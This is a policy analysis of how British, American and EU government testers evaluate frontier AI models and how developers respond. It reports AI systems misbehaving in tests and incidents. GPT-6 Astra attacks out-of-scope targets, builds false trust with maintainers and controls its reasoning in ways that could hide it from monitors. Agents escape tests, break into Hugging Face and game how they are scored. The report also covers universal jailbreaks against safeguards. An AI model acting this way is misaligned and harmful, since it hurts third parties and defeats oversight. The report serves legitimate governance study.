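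Supporters of disclosure can reply that the public can at least see a weak plan. Because every large developer must cover the same ten subjects, a journalist or a rival can compare the plans and ask why one company would release a model that another would hold back. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which should make comparison easier. A developer that lowers a threshold must publish a justification within a month. Comparison puts pressure on a developer only if customers, investors or officials care about the differences, and the first months under SB 53 offer little evidence on whether they do.

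The other reply is that legislators can start with disclosure and tighten the rules once they know more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit, which came less than a year after California's law, as such a step, from transparency to verification. But New York moved in the opposite direction when it gave up its release ban, and California has twice declined to make audits compulsory. The states have tightened their checks on whether developers keep their promises without tightening the rules on what those promises must contain.

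New York may be the first state to test how far that can change, unless Congress overrides the state laws before then. Its office must report every year from 2028, including any changes it recommends to the act, and can make rules in the meantime. The office could probably require a developer to publish the exact test score at which it would hold back a model, but the act does not clearly let the office choose that score.

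## What developers did with findings from British and American government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test models themselves, often before release, because several developers have agreed to it, whereas officials in California, New York and Illinois have to rely on what developers tell them. Neither institute can block a release or order a repair. Their record is the most direct evidence of what developers do when a government tester finds a problem and lets them decide how to respond, although all of these developers volunteered for testing.

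### What the agreements give testers

By February 2024, Britain's AISI had begun testing models before their release. That April, according to AISI, it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that these gave it access to the companies' new models before and after release. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

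By September 2025 the testers had far more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections during tests so AISI could examine the others separately. Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its safeguards, unprotected models, descriptions of weaknesses it already knew about, and live scores from its filters.

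The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. UK AISI says the work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The public learns of a finding only if the institute or the developer publishes it.

### The repairs of 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies described weaknesses the institutes had found and their own responses. The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and tested the product again after its July release. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the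 product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

CAISI's report almost certainly caused this repair, because the flaws were new to OpenAI and it acted on them within a day. The public was already using the product by then, but a release veto would probably not have protected those users, since CAISI seems to have found the flaws only after the launch. In this case, the useful power was continued access to a product already on sale.

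AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and AISI tried again, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its usage policies and retrained some of its filters, though it did not say how many reports led to a fix.

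By the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger than at the start. It also acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access. Fixing them may therefore have protected the public less than one would expect from the number of reports, although a hostile state might have had the patience and skill to find them anyway.

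The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. They found weaknesses before and after the filters went into use, and Anthropic patched some of them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones open. This redesign is better evidence of the testers' influence than a patch, since it takes more work. Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That account gives no repair times, so outsiders can't tell how long each weakness stayed open or whether Anthropic fixed it before a release.

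Two weeks later, NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies. This supports the companies' accounts, but everyone involved had a reason to say the testing had helped. The companies could advertise safer products, and the institutes could show their governments that the testing was worth paying for.

The repairs were also cheap compared with postponing a launch. If a fix costs $1 million in engineers' time and the developer would lose $1 billion if an attacker exploited the flaw, then by the calculation in the first section the fix is worth making at any risk above 0.1%. A $50 million delay is justified only if the risk is above 5%. The September 2025 cases show that developers make cheap repairs when a government tester points out a flaw, but they are poor evidence of what a developer would do if the repair meant missing a launch.

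### Claude Mythos Preview and the spread of hacking ability

When testers find that a model is good at hacking, the developer can limit who uses the model or add filters, but cannot patch out the ability, which customers may be paying for.

UK AISI reached such a finding in spring 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The test included 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6% on the expert-level tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

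Within weeks AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached 71.4% on the same expert tasks. In two of ten attempts it also completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company's network, which only one other model had done. The Mythos Preview results thus gave officials only a few weeks' warning of what a second developer's model could do. If Anthropic had withheld its model entirely, officials would still have had to prepare for GPT-5.5.

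AISI's summary of the Mythos Preview test mentions no change by Anthropic. The clearest use of the finding was to prepare defences. Around the same time, AISI published work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

### GPT-6 Astra, by date

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI designed a new test of whether the model would attack targets outside a hacking exercise. Other models had recently carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. Such attacks put malicious code into software that other programs rely on, so that it reaches everyone who uses those programs. AISI gave Astra difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could do no real harm.

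The agent attacked an outside target in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. It sometimes created false identities, or won developers' trust by making useful contributions to their project before offering them malicious code. When AISI told it more explicitly to stay off the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, Astra often asked for permission before acting. In 27% of cases, however, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised them as automated.

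On 3 September, OpenAI published the card and began releasing Astra. The card almost certainly included AISI's results by then, because its change log has no entry for adding them and Gooding quoted them in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by 8 September, a day before the first logged revision. Gooding, who writes for a software security company, pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its description of Astra as much better behaved.

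On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card's chapter on alignment, which is about whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The chapter now includes a caution that a test in which nothing goes wrong does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI did not attribute the revision to AISI.

On **28 September**, AISI published its own account, which said Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The 29.2% figure is more than double the 12% in the card, so AISI had probably changed the test or how it counted.

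The comparison with Sol was the most important addition. OpenAI had presented Astra as the better aligned of the two models, and its card gave AISI's results for Astra but not for Sol. The table shows how often each model overstepped its limits in three of OpenAI's tests and in AISI's. All four tests ran without some of the released product's safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
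| OpenAI: attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: looks for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| AISI: completes a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI's result could have innocent explanations. A better hacker completes more of the attacks it starts, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's skill rather than its willingness. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. AISI raised this problem itself and began follow-up experiments. It also said that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before overstepping.

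The same doubt applies to OpenAI's favourable results. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a private tester, found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Neither set of tests establishes which model is safer. Because the government testers had no veto, OpenAI decided how much weight to give each set.

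OpenAI added a monitoring system that is relevant to AISI's finding. It reviews Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and it can pause or end a conversation if Astra appears to be exceeding its instructions. The system runs alongside the model's work, so Astra can do harm before the system steps in. OpenAI says that its experience of using Astra internally shaped this safeguard. It had tightened its internal controls after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cyber tests in July 2026. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber ability, which required stronger protection, also rested on its own tests.

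The card does not link any repair or restriction to AISI's tests. It does describe one that followed OpenAI's own search, which found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing cyberattacks. The card's log has no entry responding to AISI's 28 September publication. The next day's entry adds an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra followed instructions about the form or content of that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with this much control could leave out anything that would alert a monitor. AISI also estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems 30.9 minutes long half the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra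 evades monitors.

OpenAI had found the same decline in its own tests and said that it took the trend very seriously. It released the model anyway because, it said, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. AISI's comparison of 28 September casts doubt on that claim, at least for difficult hacking tasks with vague instructions. It is unclear whether OpenAI had seen the figure for Sol when it decided.

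### Time and access that testers lacked

AISI could not finish all the tests it wanted to run on monitoring Astra while the model works as an agent, which is where monitoring matters most. It said that limited time had also reduced the depth of its analysis. On long hacking tasks, the interface it used left out up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning. AISI warned that the same fault in the released product could undermine monitoring that relies on those summaries.

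Apollo had three days to test Astra, with high-speed access for only two. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra was aware of being tested. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

A legal duty could help with these problems. The 21-day minimum in Senator Warner's bill would apply even if the developer was in a hurry, and the bill would cover companies that are slow to volunteer. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI about 20 months after those with Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI announced its partnership with Microsoft only in May 2026. Testers can examine a model whose weights anyone can download, such as China's Kimi K3, without the developer's permission, but only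 after its release.

Legal compulsion would be less effective at securing the developer's help. OpenAI built special configurations to help AISI follow up its early results. Anthropic spoke to the testers daily at critical times and showed them weaknesses it had already found to guide their search. Anthropic concluded that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries. A court can establish whether a company delivered the weights on time, but it would struggle to establish whether the company's engineers had been as helpful as they could be. A developer that fears a penalty may well let its lawyers decide what testers see.

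Whether access is voluntary or compulsory, the testing itself can do harm. During a hacking evaluation in 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents live internet access so they could work as a human attacker would, and turned off a model's cyber filters. It later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Two of the 19 events it identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. Such precautions would matter more if a law required every developer to hand over models with their safeguards removed, because testers would hold a larger number of dangerous models at once.

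### What voluntary cases can show about cause

No developer or institute reports in these published accounts that a government finding delayed or cancelled a release. A developer might postpone a launch and give another reason, or make the repair in time to keep to its schedule. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new safeguards, but it did so after reaching its own conclusions about the model's abilities. The documented effects of the institutes' work are repairs, redesigned safeguards and better-informed officials.

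Even the record of repairs probably makes developers look more responsive than they are. In an invented example, testers report 20 weaknesses to a developer, which repairs 12 and leaves eight because fixing them would be too expensive. If the company describes only its repairs, the public sees 12 findings and 12 repairs, when the true repair rate is 60%. The company may have good reason not to mention the other eight, since describing an open weakness would help attackers, but the omission still distorts the evidence. The institutes also need developers' goodwill to get the next model, which gives them a motive to hold back public criticism, though AISI's report on Astra shows that they don't always do so.

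Outsiders also cannot tell how much of a safeguard's improvement is due to the government when many people are testing the model at once. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025. For Astra, the company used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, and four private organisations also attacked the safeguards.

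The best evidence comes from specific findings that nobody else had made. These include the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and probably the jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. In both cases the developer learned something from a government tester and acted on it without any threat of a veto. A mandate might well produce similar repairs at a company that had never asked for outside help. It is less likely to do so at a company that avoided testing because it did not want to know about flaws or pay to fix them. The record of companies that volunteered for testing cannot show how many companies of each kind there are.

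AISI and CAISI could improve this record without new powers or any risk to security. Each year they could publish combined figures for all developers, showing how many serious weaknesses the testers reported and how many the developers fixed before release, fixed afterwards or left open. They could also publish how often a model arrived too late for them to finish testing it. Legislators considering a mandate could then see whether the main problem was getting access to models or getting developers to act on the findings.

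## The EU AI Office's power to evaluate and withdraw models

In spring 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the European Commission could not get access to the model. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times, and a Commission spokesman avoided a question about whether they had asked for access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative. In Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), an EU spokesperson promised that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed, model access".

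The EU AI Office's powers to evaluate models and request their withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2026. They come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and the Commission, the EU's executive, uses them through the office. The office can demand documents, test a model itself, request changes or a withdrawal, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. The strictest duties apply to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the models that American laws call frontier models.

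### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the Act already requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the office, can ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

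The office may first discuss the matter with the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The office decides whether to hold one, so a developer cannot demand talks to postpone a request.

### Evaluation with access to the model

Article 92 lets the office test a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For this, it needs no earlier information request or suspected breach.

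The article mentions access through an interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what this covers. Officials can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and alter its state while they interact with it. They can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. If necessary, they can make the developer turn off logging of what the testers do.

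These rules would help with problems like the incomplete interface and limited high-speed access that hampered the testers of GPT-6 Astra. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity it needs, and the developer must remove any technical limit that materially impedes the evaluation.

The developer also has some protection. The Commission must give reasons for requesting access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. The experts must keep the developer's secrets, and the developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased. As with information requests, the office may begin with a structured dialogue, in this case about the developer's internal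 tests and safeguards.

### Requests to repair or withdraw a model

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

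Oddly, the AI Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but not before it requests a model's withdrawal, a stronger measure that only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal. The Commission has not yet requested one, so car recalls are a better guide to how well recalls work in practice.

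The Commission can also settle with a developer. If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often promise to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding a breach.

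For example, a developer might promise to give a model's hacking functions only to customers it has vetted. If the developer later opened them to everyone, the Commission could reopen the case. Such a promise is firmer than a safety plan under California's SB 53, which the developer can rewrite on its own.

### Fines for refusing access

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaches the Act, fails to supply information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure.

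Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower fine for refusing access would tempt the developers whose models most needed testing. If a test was likely to expose a breach that carried a fine of 3% of turnover, a developer could save money by refusing the test and paying 1%. Article 101 sets the same maximum for both, so the developer could not count on a lower fine for refusing.

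Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the documents the findings rely on, with confidential parts removed. The fine must be proportionate and take account of any commitments the developer has made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

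The fine is also the main sanction behind a request to withdraw a model, and it may not always be large enough to make a developer comply. A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, could lose up to $1.25 billion in sales by withdrawing its main model there for three months. The maximum fine would be $600 million. If the developer considered only these two figures, it would keep selling the model and pay the fine.

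In practice, a developer that refused would also have to consider lawsuits, lost customers and the chance of a second fine. Article 101 lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the developer refused, only in a passage on how to set the amount.

### An emergency power to keep a model off the market

The July regulation also gives the Commission a power close to a release veto. Before opening formal proceedings, it may order urgent interim measures against a developer, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first find, on an initial view of the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. PPC Land's *EU draft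 reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* highlighted this power in the draft.

Developers can release models unless the Commission acts, and the Commission must first show both urgency and a likely breach, so this power is still not licensing. It would be hard to use against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule, but such cases may be rare because the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad.

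A developer might also challenge the power in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to fines. Neither provision mentions temporary bans. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach. Until a court rules, it is safer to treat the ban as an emergency power whose legal force is uncertain.

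### What the AI Office receives before a release

Most of what the office learns before a release comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the office a report on a new model before placing it on the market. The report sets out the systemic risks the developer has identified, what it has done about them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can release the model without waiting for the office to agree.

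*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the Code must still obey the Act, and Christoph notes that the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

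One weakness the reports share with California's published plans is that the developer decides what counts as safe enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. Her example is from OpenAI's tests of Astra's abilities. When Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a less capable model. She wants the office to publish a standard list of such decisions, so that every developer has to explain how it made them.

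### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

It is unclear whether the office can insist on testing a model before it goes on sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can, but Article 92 does not mention unreleased models. The article covers general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) adds only that the developer must comply once it markets the model.

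The EU AI Act's reach became an urgent question after the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests at several companies and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

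The official's reading fits the purpose of the law, since a model that hacks a company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. The wording gives that reading less support, because the exclusion depends on what the developer is using the model for and whether the developer has marketed it. A model that escapes from a test has not obviously gone on the market.

The Commission has a better textual argument based on the duties that begin before a model goes on sale. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover models in development at all. The dispute would not arise if an escaped agent was running on a model that was already on sale.

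If the narrow reading prevails, the office could not compel access to a new model before the day it is released. Senator Warner's bill would give American testers access earlier, but EU officials would have more power to act on their findings.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely, because he represents model developers in their dealings with the EU and 29 August was a Saturday. He says the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges a developer to answer them.

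Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to leading developers that the Commission has not named, and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. It covered that summary and copyright, so the figure of 30 does not show how many developers the office questioned about dangerous capabilities.

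The Act imposed these duties from August 2025, before the Commission could fine companies for breaching them. A year later, more than 30 companies still had not published the summary. They were not necessarily frontier developers, which have more to lose from bad publicity, but their failure to publish suggests that a legal duty without a penalty is easy to neglect.

All the companies that received the safety questions replied, and the office was still studying their answers in November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models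 are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor.

Press reports in October gave a slightly different sequence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests to the two companies as a first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the August requests were general and the specific questions about the incidents went out in November. The October reports may therefore have been about the August requests.

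As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 the Commission had not evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a developer under the Act. No developer had publicly said that the office's questions led it to fix or delay a model. Developers may have made changes privately after answering, but so far the office has used only its weakest power, which is to ask them questions.

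### What officials learned about the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known of the summer's incidents helps show whether a duty to report gives officials a full picture. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test would score them.

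The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then OpenAI had nothing to report, however strict its legal duty. It then seems to have reported promptly. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had both informed the Commission before going public.

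By November the Commission was less satisfied. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her remarks do not necessarily contradict the July statement. The two companies may have reported their most serious incidents early while other incidents came out later, and she said other companies had also had incidents.

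An official who relies on reports depends on the company to notice an incident, recognise that it must report it, and describe it fully. Larger fines might help with the last two, because they punish a failure to report. They do much less about attacks the company hasn't noticed, though they do give it a reason to watch its agents more closely.

An Article 92 evaluation might not have caught the Hugging Face attack either. Testers learn what a model can do, so they might have discovered that this one tends to break out of tests, but they would not normally see a gap in the developer's own test environments. Somebody has to watch how the company works over a longer period to find that.

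### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is considering "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have much the same access as its employees to unreleased models, internal systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The workshop is to discuss whether evaluators should also see training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether the developer should warn them of new training methods. It will also discuss what evaluators may publish, and whether they should rotate or wait before taking a job with the company they have assessed.

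Access to incident records would address Virkkunen's complaint, because an evaluator could count incidents without waiting for the company to report them. It would not have guaranteed an earlier warning about Hugging Face. OpenAI's own staff had this access and still took a week after the attack ended to trace it to their agents.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. So far, developers decide whether to embed outside teams. Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed a few days later to embedded outside evaluators. Both were the company's own decisions. Under Article 92, the Commission could compel employee-level access to a model for an evaluation, but the article probably would not support a permanent presence, because each request must state its purpose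 and the access must suit that evaluation.

### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office has few staff relative to its powers. Brussels Signal put its staff at dozens of technical experts, lawyers and economists, who have far more to do than test frontier models. Christoph said the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. He cited a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026 also made the office responsible for AI products that a company builds on its own models, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

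The AI Office can get outside help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels cost much less than an evaluation, and the office may learn things from them that a developer leaves out of its reports.

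Evaluators' independence will be harder to secure. The people who know best how to test frontier models often do so under contract to the companies that make them, as Apollo did for OpenAI. The July regulation does not bar these people, but the Commission must weigh their contracts before appointing them. It may have very few evaluators to choose from if it is strict, but if it is lenient, it will have to rely on people who may want more work from the developer.

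### Dialogue or early sanctions

The office calls its informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice". It began them a year before it could impose fines, and it planned to continue them after August and use its formal powers where talks were not enough. There is good reason to start with talks, because developers know more about their models than the office does and will explain more to officials who are not preparing a case against them. A small office can also hold many conversations with the effort that one contested fine would take. Although the talks are informal, developers have a reason to take them seriously, because the officials can now demand access to their models.

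Critics reply that this reason weakens with each month that passes without action. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders that the whole system's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". In November, according to Uuk, another open letter, whose supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if needed, market removal and fines. Its supporters also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' statements about themselves.

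The EU's fine can deter a rich developer only if the developer believes the Commission will impose it, as the calculation in the first section shows. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $50 million by releasing a model in breach of the Act. The maximum fine of $600 million outweighs that saving only if the developer puts the chance of paying it above about 8%. If it expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be above 83%.

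Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. He gives no example of a platform that changed its conduct for this reason. If he is right, the lack of fines against AI developers after four months matters less than the lack of any public investigation beyond written questions.

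Virkkunen has said that the first step is always a request for information. The Act requires this when the office wants to check compliance, because the office may then evaluate a model only if the information is insufficient. Asking first is a matter of policy when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An attack by hundreds of escaped agents would seem to qualify as such a risk, provided that the Act covers the models involved.

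Politics may explain some of the caution. Soares reported that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so a fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar response.

An evaluation would cause less conflict than a fine, because the Commission can investigate a systemic risk without accusing anyone of a breach. It would also be the first real test of whether developers hand over their weights when a government demands them, and whether the office has enough skilled staff to learn something from the weights the developer does not already know.

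## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. This led Anthropic to shut both models down worldwide the same evening. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that invited developers to let the government test their models and explicitly created no licensing requirement. The US has no law that sets out how officials can seek the withdrawal of an AI model. The EU has one, but its officials have not yet sought a withdrawal under it.

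### The executive order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register, told agencies to design a voluntary procedure. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building was a "covered frontier model", a label based on the model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA would decide, using a classified benchmark. If the model qualified, the developer could give officials up to 30 days of early access and work with them to choose the trusted partners who would receive it next. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

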